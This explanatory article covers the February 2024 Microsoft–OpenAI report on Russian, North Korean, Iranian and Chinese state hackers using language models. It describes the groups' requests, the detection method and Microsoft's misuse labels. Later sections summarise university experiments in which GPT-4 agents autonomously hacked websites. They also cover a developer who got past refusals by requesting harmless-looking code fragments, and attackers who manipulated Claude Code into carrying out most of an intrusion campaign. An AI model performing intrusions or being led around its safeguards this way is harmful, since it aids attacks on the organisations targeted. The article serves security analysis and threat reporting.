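# The Microsoft–OpenAI report of February 2024 on state hackers using language models

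## What was published and how the accounts were found

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that five hacking groups linked to the governments of Russia, North Korea, Iran and China had been using OpenAI's language models. Each company published a post about it on its own website, and the two posts together make up the February 2024 report. A language model is an AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that produces text and computer code in reply to written requests. Most of the groups' requests were ordinary, such as looking something up, translating a paper or finding the error in a script. OpenAI closed the accounts that it could connect with the groups.

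Neither company had found a significant attack that relied on the models. Satter's Reuters report, *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran using its AI tools*, noted that Western security officials had been warning since 2023 that attackers were abusing such tools, but had offered few specifics. Bob Rotsted, who led OpenAI's work on cybersecurity threats, told Satter that this was "one of the first, if not the first" cases of an AI company publicly discussing how attackers use AI. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) called the company the first AI research lab to publish reports on its disruptions, without Rotsted's qualification. China's embassy in Washington responded to the allegations by objecting to "groundless smears". Russian, North Korean and Iranian officials did not immediately reply to Reuters.

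### The groups and their names

A state-affiliated group is a hacking group that investigators attribute to a government or to people working for one. Members are mostly government employees, often in military intelligence or a security service, who are assigned to carry out espionage over the internet, according to Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, in The Microsoft Azure Security Podcast's *Episode 95* (2024). She described the lone hacker as mostly fictional. Many state hackers rely on spear-phishing, which uses deceptive messages written for a particular person or small group.

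Threat intelligence is the tracking of attackers, their tools and their methods so that defenders can recognise them. DeGrippo compared it to knowledge about burglars. A householder may know that nobody has broken in, but it helps much more to know who has tried, what car they drive and which other houses on the street they have entered. Analysts look at a group's infrastructure (the servers, internet addresses, domains and accounts it uses) and its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the field's term for how attackers operate. With enough of this material, they can make an attribution, a judgement that a particular group is responsible for particular activity.

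A "group" is therefore something that analysts assemble from evidence, and two firms with different evidence may draw its edges differently. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a widely used public catalogue of attackers and their methods, defines groups as clusters of activity that the security community tracks under a common name. It warns that one organisation's group may overlap only in part with another's. Hence the profusion of names. The hackers whom Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard are APT28 or Fancy Bear to other firms, and MITRE lists more than a dozen labels for them in all, under a single entry that it attributes to Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. ("APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", which many people in the field now use loosely for any state-backed group.)

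Microsoft's own names follow a weather scheme introduced ten months before the report (Microsoft, 2023). The second word identifies the country: Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China. The first word distinguishes one group from another. Microsoft labels a newly noticed cluster "Storm" followed by a four-digit number, and gives it a full name once analysts understand its infrastructure, tools, victims and motives well. All five groups in the February 2024 report had full names, so Microsoft believed it already knew them well.

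| Microsoft's name | Country and affiliation | Microsoft's older name | Overlapping names at other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia, GRU Unit 26165 | STRONTIUM | APT28, Fancy Bear |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | THALLIUM | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard | CURIUM | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | CHROMIUM | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, BRONZE UNIVERSITY |
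| Salmon Typhoon | China | SODIUM | APT4, Maverick Panda |

Press coverage mixed these names. Bajak's Associated Press article, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (2024), referred to Fancy Bear, Kimsuky and Maverick Panda. The names overlap, but not exactly. For example, Microsoft dates Crimson Sandstorm's activity from at least 2017, while MITRE's entry for the group starts in July 2018. In June 2025 Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike published a guide for translating between their names, but Microsoft stressed in *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* that it was not trying to create a single standard.

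### Microsoft's position and the three documents

Microsoft had several interests in the matter. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to *Nation-State Hackers Use AI to Boost Cyber Operations* (Pashankar, 2024). OpenAI relied heavily on Microsoft's computers to train its models (CyberScoop, *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models*), and Microsoft used those models to power its own software (AFP, *State-backed hackers for Russia, China, Iran use ChatGPT*, 2024). Microsoft also sells security products that use findings from the threat intelligence team that identified the five groups. It was also a target, having disclosed in January 2024 that Midnight Blizzard, another suspected Russian group, had compromised the emails of its executives and security staff.

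Some security professionals disliked Microsoft both building language models and selling security tools. Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why Microsoft did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create", as Bajak reported. Microsoft has a clear conflict of interest, since it gains from alarm about AI-equipped hackers as a seller of security tools, but also gains as an investor in OpenAI from news that the hackers got little out of AI.

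The fullest account is the technical post on Microsoft's security blog. It profiles each group and labels the ways it used large language models (LLMs), which Microsoft calls "LLM-themed TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures). An appendix defines nine such labels. Microsoft was working with MITRE to add them to MITRE's public catalogues so that other defenders could describe the same behaviour in the same terms.

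OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) is much shorter. It has one sentence on each group's requests and refers readers to Microsoft for technical detail. Most of the rest covers OpenAI's own policy. It also relates the findings to earlier tests in which GPT-4 had offered attackers only "limited, incremental" help.

On the same day, Microsoft released the sixth issue of Cyber Signals, its security threat briefing for a broader business readership. The issue, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), condenses the findings and adds no new evidence about the five groups. Much of it covers fraud with cloned voices, advice on login security and staff training, and Copilot for Security, a Microsoft product then in preview. Microsoft advertised that people using Copilot had been 44 percent more accurate and 26 percent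 faster, based on its own randomised trial of 149 security novices.

### From known attackers to closed accounts

Microsoft described the core of the detection method in one sentence of its technical post. The following sequence of steps is based on that sentence, the surrounding text, and OpenAI's account.

1. Through long tracking, Microsoft attributes infrastructure and digital identities to particular groups. Its analysts and automated systems keep comparing these traces, partly to notice when a group tries to evade detection or takes up a new technology.
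2. Microsoft collects activity from infrastructure that it has already attributed to a group, and finds signs that the group is using language models.
3. Microsoft shares what it has observed with OpenAI.
4. OpenAI looks for misuse on its own platform and closes the accounts that it identifies.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Microsoft has watched a server send spear-phishing messages for Emerald Sleet and later sees the same server connect to ChatGPT. That connection is a lead even if Microsoft doesn't know what anyone typed. Microsoft passes it to OpenAI, which can look for the account behind the connection and examine how its owner has been using the model.

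The search thus began with known attackers. Neither company described scanning all users' conversations for suspicious ones and then identifying who wrote them. Such a scan would probably have worked badly here, because the requests were unremarkable except for who sent them. "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user," Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Satter. A question about radar imaging looks much the same whether it comes from an engineering student or a GRU officer.

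Starting from the sender also limits what the method can find. It works only for groups that Microsoft already knows, and only when they use equipment that Microsoft has already tied to them. It misses a known group that signs up through an address not linked to it, and any mistake in the original attribution carries over to the account. The last step also requires a provider that can monitor its users. OpenAI offered its models only through its own chatbot and a programming interface, which let it monitor use fairly closely, as CyberScoop observed. The developer of an open-weight model can't do the same, because anyone can download the model's files and run them out of the developer's sight.

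The companies did not explain which traces, such as an internet address, email address, phone number or payment, connected a group's infrastructure with an OpenAI account, or how sure they had to be before closing the account. They gave no dates for the closures, although Microsoft wrote that Salmon Typhoon had been using language models throughout 2023. Microsoft knew the content of some requests in detail, including a case in which the model refused to help with potentially malicious code, so its analysts had somehow obtained information about the conversations. Neither company explained whether OpenAI supplied that information, or in what form, and this omission later contributed to a dispute about privacy.

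OpenAI wrote only that it had acted on "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft". The Microsoft researcher Anna Seitz discussed the case in August 2024 in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Black Basta and the Use of LLMs by Threat Actors*. She repeated that OpenAI had terminated all the identified accounts but did not say how it had identified them. OpenAI again relied on outside information in *SweetSpecter* (2024), published that October, when it linked another set of accounts to a suspected Chinese group based on an assessment from an unnamed "credible source".

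It is hard to tell what share of the state groups using language models these five represent. Microsoft wrote that it was tracking more than 300 groups, including 160 nation-state groups and 50 ransomware groups, criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment. These numbers cover every group Microsoft follows, whether or not it uses AI, and Microsoft had already published the same numbers in April 2023. A later Microsoft count was much higher, at more than 1,500 groups, including over 600 nation-state groups.

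The share of state hackers using language models therefore can't be calculated by dividing five by 160, which gives about 3 percent. Microsoft called the five profiles a "sample", chosen because they best represented the tactics, techniques and procedures that the industry would need to track. OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted five state-affiliated actors, and did not call them a sample. Both statements can be true if Microsoft had seen more groups than it described, but neither company gave a total for the groups it had found using the models, and both declined to tell Reuters how many accounts OpenAI had closed.

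### The four principles and the ban

Along with the findings, Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with attackers who use AI. The principles apply to state-backed hackers, groups that run manipulation campaigns, and the cybercrime syndicates that Microsoft tracks.

- **Act.** When Microsoft detects an identified attacker in any of its AI services, it will take "appropriate action", such as disabling accounts, terminating services or limiting access.
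- **Notify other providers.** When it sees an attacker using another company's AI, it will promptly tell that company and share the relevant data, so that the company can verify the finding and act under its own policies.
- **Collaborate.** It will regularly exchange information with others about attackers' use of AI.
- **Be transparent.** It will inform the public about the use it detects in its systems and the measures it takes, "as appropriate".

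Microsoft's promise to notify other providers closely matches what it had just done with OpenAI. OpenAI set out a four-part approach that also includes disrupting attackers, exchanging information and informing the public ("when warranted"), and adds a commitment to use what it learns from misuse to improve its safeguards. Both companies kept control over what to publish, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse.

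Burt stated the policy more bluntly than the written principles do. He told Satter that, whether or not a tracked group had broken any law or terms of service, "we don't want them to have access to this technology". On that reading, the ban depends entirely on who is asking, and a Forest Blizzard officer who wanted only help with a cover letter would still be barred. The written principles are looser because they allow Microsoft to limit a group's access instead of ending it.

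The ban did not cover Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Burt defended the stricter rule for AI by saying the technology was "both new and incredibly powerful". The distinction is awkward because Microsoft itself likened some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine for public information, and the group could still type those questions into Bing.

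## What the five groups asked the models to do

Because the requests were so ordinary, they mean little until one sets them beside what analysts already knew about each group.

Neither company's post includes any prompts or answers. Outsiders have only the companies' descriptions, which mix what an account asked about with guesses about why. The companies usually hedge these guesses with words such as "likely", "may" or "suggest", and the guesses seem to rest more on the group's past activity than on anything unusual in the request.

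### Forest Blizzard (Russia)

Forest Blizzard, the GRU group, targets governments, NGOs, and organisations in defence, transport, energy and technology. Microsoft described it as extremely active against organisations in Ukraine or connected with the war there. The group asked the models about satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and specific technical parameters. It also asked for help with basic scripts to automate tasks such as handling files and selecting data.

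Microsoft wrote that the satellite and radar research "may pertain to conventional military operations in Ukraine", and that the questions suggested an attempt to learn about satellite capabilities in depth. OpenAI called the same activity "open-source research", meaning research using public material, and mentioned neither Ukraine nor a purpose. CyberScoop went further, writing that the answers could conceivably inform attacks on satellite communications in Ukraine. The companies observed only the group's questions. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night, so an army at war has good reason to study them even if it doesn't plan to hack one.

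### Emerald Sleet (North Korea)

Emerald Sleet gathers intelligence from people who study North Korea. It had recently posed as reputable academic institutions and NGOs and written to experts, hoping they would reply with their views on foreign policy towards the country. Such a reply gives the group intelligence even if the expert never opens an infected file.

Its requests closely match that work. The group asked the models to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts concerned with defence or with North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. It also had them draft text that Microsoft thought would "likely" go into spear-phishing messages. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that the text "could be used" in phishing, and described the experts more broadly as working on defence issues in the Asia-Pacific region. OpenAI did not mention in its post that the group was looking up its usual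 victims.

Emerald Sleet also asked about publicly known software flaws. Microsoft's example is "Follina", a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool. Defenders also look up such flaws to fix them, and understanding a published flaw is much easier than finding a new one. Microsoft did not report that the group attacked anyone with what it learned. The group's remaining requests were for basic scripts and help with web technologies.

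### Crimson Sandstorm (Iran)

Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, has targeted defence, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology. It often plants malicious code on websites its targets visit (a "watering hole" attack) and deceives people into giving up access or information (social engineering). It delivers its own malware, written with Microsoft's .NET programming tools, some of which communicates with the hackers by email.

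The group had the models write phishing emails. One pretended to come from an international development agency, and another tried to draw prominent feminists to a website about feminism that the attackers had built. These are the most concrete requests in any of the five profiles. Microsoft described the emails as phishing, while OpenAI said only that they were likely phishing and left out both examples.

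Crimson Sandstorm also asked for code to build apps and websites, collect data from web pages, and send information from a computer by email. The email code it requested resembles the group's known malware, but Microsoft did not claim that the malware included any code from the models.

The companies differ more on evasion. Microsoft said the group was "attempting to use" models to develop code that would escape detection, and to learn how to switch off antivirus software. OpenAI wrote that the group had researched "common ways malware could evade detection". Reading about evasion is much less than writing code for it, and Microsoft's word "attempting" leaves open whether the models helped at all.

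The Iranian and North Korean groups both used the models to generate text, but neither company reported that anyone had received a message containing it or clicked on a link. CyberScoop went beyond this evidence when it reported that the companies were seeing the groups use the technology "to trick victims into visiting malicious sites".

### Charcoal Typhoon (China) and the i-Soon charges

Charcoal Typhoon's targets include governments, universities, communications infrastructure, and oil and gas companies. Microsoft said most of the group's activity was in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal, and that the group was also interested in people around the world who oppose China's policies.

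The group used the models to research technologies, software flaws and widely available security tools, and to write and refine scripts. It also used them for translation and other help with communication, which Microsoft inferred was "likely to establish connections or manipulate targets". Microsoft also reported requests about advanced commands and deeper access to a system, which it considered typical of a hacker who has already broken in. These requests are probably the most worrying item in the profile, but OpenAI did not mention them. It did report research into "various companies", which Microsoft left out. Overall, Microsoft judged that the group had made a "limited exploration" of how models could help its technical work.

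In March 2025, US authorities released some evidence about who these hackers might be. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* charges eight people who had worked for the Chinese company i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. It alleges that i-Soon hacked for that ministry and the Ministry of State Security from about 2016 to 2023, billing them between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Prosecutors have not proved these allegations in court, and all ten defendants were at large when the charges became public.

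The identification of i-Soon with Charcoal Typhoon comes from an FBI notice, *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025), which lists eight names under which analysts publicly track i-Soon's activities, including Charcoal Typhoon, Chromium, Aquatic Panda and Red Hotel. The name Charcoal Typhoon does not appear in the indictment or in the U.S. Department of Justice's press release of the same day, *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*.

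The FBI's match is only partly independent of Microsoft's attribution. The FBI had its own investigation to draw on, but it gave no evidence for the match, and the phrase "publicly tracked" suggests that it relied at least partly on the security industry's labels. The targets partly overlap. The indictment covers Taiwan's foreign ministry and overseas critics of the Chinese government, who fit Microsoft's profile, but also the foreign ministries of India, South Korea and Indonesia, countries Microsoft did not list. The FBI's notice is good evidence that Charcoal Typhoon works for the Chinese state and somewhat weaker evidence that it is i-Soon. It is no evidence that i-Soon's staff wrote the prompts, since neither the notice nor the indictment mentions language models.

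If the identification is right, "state-affiliated" covers different arrangements. Forest Blizzard is part of a military intelligence service, whereas i-Soon was a business with, at times, more than 100 employees. It took orders from ministries, but it also hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. The indictment quotes its internal rules for spear-phishing, which banned mass mailings and included the instruction "Must chat with the target first before giving the link." A firm whose staff had to chat with foreign victims would find a good translator useful.

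### Salmon Typhoon (China)

Salmon Typhoon has been active for more than a decade, with quiet periods, and has targeted US defence contractors, government agencies and companies that work on cryptography. It asked the models about intelligence agencies, notable individuals, domestic concerns, matters of strategic interest and other hacking groups. Microsoft compared these questions to search-engine queries and thought the group was testing how well models could supply information on sensitive topics. The group also had the models translate computing terms and technical papers, and find errors in code.

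Some requests were closer to hacking. Microsoft reported that the group showed an interest in particular file types and in ways to hide things within an operating system. It took this as a sign that the group wanted to refine the commands it runs on victims' computers. OpenAI described research into "common ways processes could be hidden on a system" but did not give a purpose for it.

Salmon Typhoon also received the only refusal in the five profiles. Microsoft wrote that the model declined when the group asked for help developing code "with potential malicious intent". OpenAI, whose model it was, did not mention the refusal and wrote only that the group had used its services to "assist with coding". CyberScoop reported that the group had "failed to bypass the model's guardrails", which suggests repeated attempts, but Microsoft did not say whether the group tried more than once.

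The refusal shows that the model's safeguards worked at least once. The refusal rate is unknown because Microsoft did not report how many such requests there were or how the model responded to Crimson Sandstorm's questions about evading detection.

### Microsoft's labels

Microsoft sorted all these requests into its LLM-themed TTPs. Each label names an ordinary part of an attacker's work and how a model helps with it. For instance, Microsoft labelled Emerald Sleet's search for experts on North Korea "LLM-informed reconnaissance", because reconnaissance means gathering information before an attack. It labelled the messages the group drafted for such experts "LLM-supported social engineering". Microsoft gives a group each label at most once, however many requests the label covers.

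The five profiles contain 17 labels in total, of seven kinds. Microsoft's appendix defines nine kinds, but these do not include all seven used in the profiles.

| Label (each begins with "LLM-") | Groups with this label | Count | In the appendix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| enhanced scripting techniques | All five | 5 | Yes |
| informed reconnaissance | All except Crimson Sandstorm | 4 | Yes |
| supported social engineering | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon | 3 | Yes |
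| refined operational command techniques | Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon | 2 | No |
| assisted vulnerability research | Emerald Sleet | 1 | Yes |
| enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Crimson Sandstorm | 1 | Yes |
| aided technical translation and explanation | Salmon Typhoon | 1 | No |
| aided development | None | 0 | Yes |
| optimized payload crafting | None | 0 | Yes |
| directed security feature bypass | None | 0 | Yes |
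| advised resource development | None | 0 | Yes |

Four labels went unused because the appendix also drew on what Microsoft called "other potential misuse of AI", so it includes things that attackers might do as well as things these five groups had done. The two missing labels are harder to explain, because Microsoft called the appendix a full list that included what it had found in its investigations. Microsoft also said its research covered prompt injections (instructions slipped into a model's input to make it misbehave) and fraud, but the five profiles include neither.

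Microsoft did not apply the labels very consistently either. Emerald Sleet's questions about software flaws count as vulnerability research, while Charcoal Typhoon's count as reconnaissance. Emerald Sleet's search for experts also counts as reconnaissance, although the appendix defines that as gathering intelligence on technologies and potential vulnerabilities. No group has the label for developing tools, even though Microsoft wrote that Charcoal Typhoon had used the models to support "tooling development". A zero in the table may therefore mean only that Microsoft filed the requests under another label.

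The tally still shows the range of uses. Help with scripts was the only use common to all five groups, and therefore to all four countries, as CyberScoop noted. The tally doesn't show how often each group used the models. Forest Blizzard has two labels and Salmon Typhoon has four, but Forest Blizzard could have sent ten times as many prompts. The tally doesn't measure success either, since Microsoft counted the request that the model refused toward the five under scripting. Measuring harm would require knowing what the groups did with the answers.

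### Later use of the labels

OpenAI later used a modified set of Microsoft's labels. *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), its case study of accounts linked to two other Chinese groups, sorts seven examples of activity under five labels from what it calls the "LLM ATT&CK framework". Three of the labels are Microsoft's: scripting, vulnerability research and payload crafting. A payload is the malicious code that an attack delivers. Microsoft had not applied the payload crafting label to any of its five groups, but OpenAI used it for requests for ways to disguise malware and make it harder to analyse. The other two labels, "LLM Guided Infrastructure Profiling" and "LLM-Advised Strategic Planning", are not on Microsoft's list.

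MITRE did not add the framework's labels to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods, although the framework's name makes it sound like part of ATT&CK. On 11 March 2024, less than four weeks after the report, MITRE did add an entry called "Artificial Intelligence" for attackers who obtain access to AI tools. The copy in Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites both companies' posts, including Microsoft's for a list of tasks that AI may support, from reconnaissance and basic scripts to "even developing payloads". The five profiles don't support the payload item, which appears only in Microsoft's appendix.

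MITRE also added the findings to its entries on individual groups, under methods it already listed, and dropped most of the hedging. MITRE's *APT28 (G0007)*, which covers Forest Blizzard, presents the satellite research as fact and lists it under gathering information about a victim organisation, although neither company had named a victim. MITRE's *Kimsuky (G0094)* lists Emerald Sleet's search for targets under two methods, so counting MITRE's entries would raise the same problem as counting Microsoft's labels.

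The closest match to one of Microsoft's labels is MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), which covers attackers who use AI to research people and organisations. It includes the searches for experts that Microsoft's definition of reconnaissance left out. It cites the Microsoft post and gives Emerald Sleet, under the name Kimsuky, as one of two examples. MITRE notes that the organisation being researched cannot see much of this activity, so defenders depend on AI providers to report it. The same update added an entry on generating content such as phishing messages, but according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, that entry does not cite Microsoft's post.

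Microsoft had also named ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of threats to AI systems, as a possible place for the labels, but they fit less naturally there. MITRE describes reconnaissance in ATLAS as a way to learn about the AI a victim uses and tailor attacks to it, whereas the five groups were using AI as a tool against other targets. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added more AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Microsoft's follow-up, *AI as tradecraft* (2026), traces attackers' use of AI through the stages of an attack.

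## What "limited, incremental" meant and how it has held up

It is easy to take a single message from the February 2024 report, that hackers were not yet getting much out of AI. The companies actually made three separate claims:

1. They had not yet seen any "particularly novel or unique" technique that came from attackers' use of AI.
2. They had not found any significant attack using the language models they "monitor closely".
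3. GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI already offered.

The claims about techniques and attacks come from Microsoft's technical post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), and the claim about GPT-4 comes from OpenAI. Both companies used the word "incremental", but Microsoft was describing the attackers' moves, which it called "early-stage, incremental", and OpenAI was describing the model. A group can make small, hesitant moves with a powerful tool, so Microsoft could be right about the groups even if OpenAI was wrong about GPT-4.

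### The evidence for each claim

Microsoft's two claims rest on the accounts that the companies observed. There is little reason to doubt them as statements of what the companies had seen, but they are narrow. "Particularly novel" does not rule out slightly novel techniques, Microsoft did not define "significant", and the models it monitored closely did not include other developers' models or open-weight ones.

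The claim about attacks is also hard to verify because an attack happens on the victim's computers, where the model's provider usually can't see it. OpenAI could see a request for a phishing email, but not whether anyone sent it. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which covers later cases, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not independently verify what one group of hackers had done outside its platform. Microsoft was better placed, since it tracks attacks on its customers, but it would still have had to match a particular attack to a particular conversation, which neither company described doing.

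The claim about GPT-4 rests on red-team tests, which are commissioned attempts to misuse a model. OpenAI wrote that it had run them with outside cybersecurity experts. They are very probably the tests in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which OpenAI published when it released the model. The experts tried GPT-4 on two kinds of work:

- **Software flaws.** GPT-4 could explain some flaws, provided the source code was short enough for the model to take in at once. It did poorly at building exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw.
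- **Social engineering.** GPT-4 struggled to list targets and to work recent facts into a phishing message. Once a tester supplied background on the target, it wrote realistic messages, and one tester used it to draft emails to a company's employees.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting flaws or moving around a network, and that it was worse than those tools at finding new flaws. It could speed up routine tasks such as reading logs or summarising data from an attack.

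"Limited, incremental" is a fair summary of those results, but OpenAI published few details about them. It gave no success rates and did not state how many experts took part or how many tasks they tried. The tests were also at least eleven months old by February 2024. The same document describes separate tests in which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether GPT-4 could act on its own, for example by phishing a chosen person or hiding its traces on a server. The model did badly, but OpenAI cautioned that the center had not tested the final version or trained the model further for the task, and that a reliable judgement would require both. OpenAI attached no such caution to the cybersecurity results.

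The groups' behaviour doesn't match the test results perfectly either. Listing targets was one of the tasks GPT-4 had done badly, yet Emerald Sleet used it to identify experts and think tanks. Either the model had improved or the group was getting poor answers, which may have been good enough for its purposes.

### From modest requests to a modest model

In the subtitle of its post, OpenAI wrote that its findings "show" that its models offer only limited, incremental capabilities. In the body it wrote only that the groups' activities "are consistent with" the red-team results. The subtitle is a much stronger claim. To get there from the groups' requests, one needs four premises:

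1. The accounts belonged to capable state hackers.
2. Those hackers made modest requests.
3. Hackers that capable would have discovered and used anything more powerful the model could do.
4. They would have done so on accounts that the companies could see.

Microsoft had tracked the groups for a long time, which supports premise 1, and the companies' descriptions support premise 2. Premise 3 is doubtful because people who are still trying out a tool haven't found its limits, and Microsoft's own descriptions suggest that two of the groups were at that stage. Microsoft described Forest Blizzard as "exploring the use cases of a new technology" and called Salmon Typhoon's engagement "tentative", perhaps part of "an experimental phase".

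Premise 4 is even weaker, because a careful group could have kept its most sensitive work on equipment Microsoft had not linked to it, or used an open-weight model. The refusal Salmon Typhoon received also doesn't show what the model could have written for someone who got around its safeguards.

"Consistent with" is accurate but commits OpenAI to very little. Even if GPT-4 had been far more useful to hackers than the red-team experts thought, five groups that were still getting used to it might well have sent the same questions about scripts and translations. Those questions are therefore weak evidence of how useful the model could be. They have some value as evidence, because a spectacular misuse would have refuted OpenAI's claim and none turned up.

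Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software security firm AppOmni, made a better argument for the modest reading in Dark Reading's *Microsoft, OpenAI* (2024). It depends on the skill of the users and doesn't assume anything about the model's limits. Thacker argued that any group effective enough for Microsoft to track can probably write software well already. A model may help it write malware faster, but the group already had malware. Uplift is what the model adds to what an attacker could already do, so a skilled group may gain little even from a very capable model.

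By the same reasoning, the modest finding does not apply to unskilled hackers, who have more to gain. Thacker expected even skilled groups to gain some advantage. Models are good at translating code between programming languages, which could let a group attack systems that its malware had not previously supported. Thacker also acknowledged that a group with a novel use "could still be in stealth", undetected by the companies. Thacker reported seeing fully autonomous AI agents that could find and exploit real flaws, and thought it would be dangerous if attackers had built something similar.

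### The Illinois experiments

Researchers at the University of Illinois published results from such an agent in February 2024, the same month as the report. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools, see the results and choose its next step without waiting for a person. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a web browser, a command line, a way to run code and six public documents about web hacking. They prompted it to be creative and to change strategy when an attempt failed. The whole program took as few as 85 lines of code.

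The team built 15 websites, each with a different flaw, and isolated them from the internet. They asked the agent to hack each site without telling it what the flaw was, and gave it five ten-minute tries. In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues moved on to 15 published flaws in real open-source software, such as website plugins and Python packages, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. This time the agent could read the public description of each flaw.

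| | Websites (February 2024) | Published flaws (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have a description of the flaw? | No | Yes |
| GPT-4, at least one success in five tries | 11 of 15 (73%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| GPT-4, share of single tries that succeeded | 43% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5, at least one success in five tries | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Eight open-weight models | 0 of 15 each | 0 of 15 each |
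| Estimated cost per GPT-4 success | $9.81 | $8.80 |

Memorisation can't explain the April result. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training cutoff, and the agent exploited nine of those 11. It failed on two flaws in total. One was on a website it had trouble navigating, and the other had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused an agent prompted in English. Finding flaws was much harder for the agent than exploiting them. When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of cases and exploited only one of the 15.

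These numbers seem to conflict with the red-team finding that GPT-4 was poor at building exploits. Part of the explanation is probably how much help the model was given. In the February experiment, removing the documents and detailed prompt cut the agent's success rate from 73 percent to 13 percent, so a test that gave GPT-4 less help could easily have missed most of what it could do. Fang and colleagues also found that OpenAI's programming interface did not block the hacking.

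The experiments also have large limits. No defender was watching the isolated systems, and the April set contained only flaws that the team could reproduce. The team also tried the February agent on about 50 real websites, picked partly because they were old and so more likely to have flaws. The agent found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. Two free scanning tools scored zero in April, but this comparison makes GPT-4 look a little better than it should, because the scanners can't exploit flaws by themselves and couldn't test for some of the 15. The researchers also withheld their prompts from the public, in April at OpenAI's request, which makes the results harder for others to check.

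None of this was a new ability for a group like Forest Blizzard. The researchers estimated that a human expert needs about half an hour for each of the published flaws. The agent could do the same work for a few dollars, with no expert present, on as many targets as someone would pay for. That made "incremental" already a doubtful description of GPT-4 as a cheap replacement for skilled hackers' labour, though it was a reasonable one of GPT-4 as their assistant.

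### The later record

OpenAI stood by its finding through 2025. In June, after closing accounts linked to two more Chinese groups, it reported no evidence that they had gained capabilities not available from public resources. In October, it again found no new tactics in its hacking cases, having reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. Hackers were adding AI to the way they already worked. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes one set of accounts, apparently serving Chinese intelligence, whose users mainly sought "incremental efficiency", such as phishing emails with fewer language errors and faster debugging.

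The same cases also showed signs of change. One hacker in the June case was researching how to give a model the results of a network scan, have it write the next command, and feed that command's output back in to get another. The Illinois agents used the same loop. In October OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who, when the model refused direct requests, asked for innocent-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

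OpenAI's standard was also lenient. It considered whether a hacker could have got the same help from public sources, but not how much time or how many people that would have taken. By that standard, a group that used familiar methods to break into ten times as many networks would still have no "novel capability".

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a case in which attackers used AI mainly to work faster and with less labour. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how they manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into carrying out intrusions. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government,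 and the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal. They breached a small number of the organisations, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

By Anthropic's own figures, the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though that doesn't measure how well it did it. Most of the targets apparently resisted the attack. Still, state hackers had handed most of the labour of a campaign to a model, and none of the five profiles from February 2024 describes anything close to that level of automation. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in October about its own users, because each provider sees only its own platform and the attackers used Claude.

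Microsoft published another study on the subject in March 2026, which its 2024 post now links to at the top. Microsoft found that most malicious use of AI still consisted of producing text, code or media, while people kept control of aims, targets and the decision to launch an attack. Some of the examples resemble those in the 2024 profiles. North Korean hackers whom Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet, who get remote IT jobs under false identities, asked models for lists of names and email formats for their invented personas. They also used AI to put their faces into stolen identity documents, and used software to disguise their accents in job interviews.

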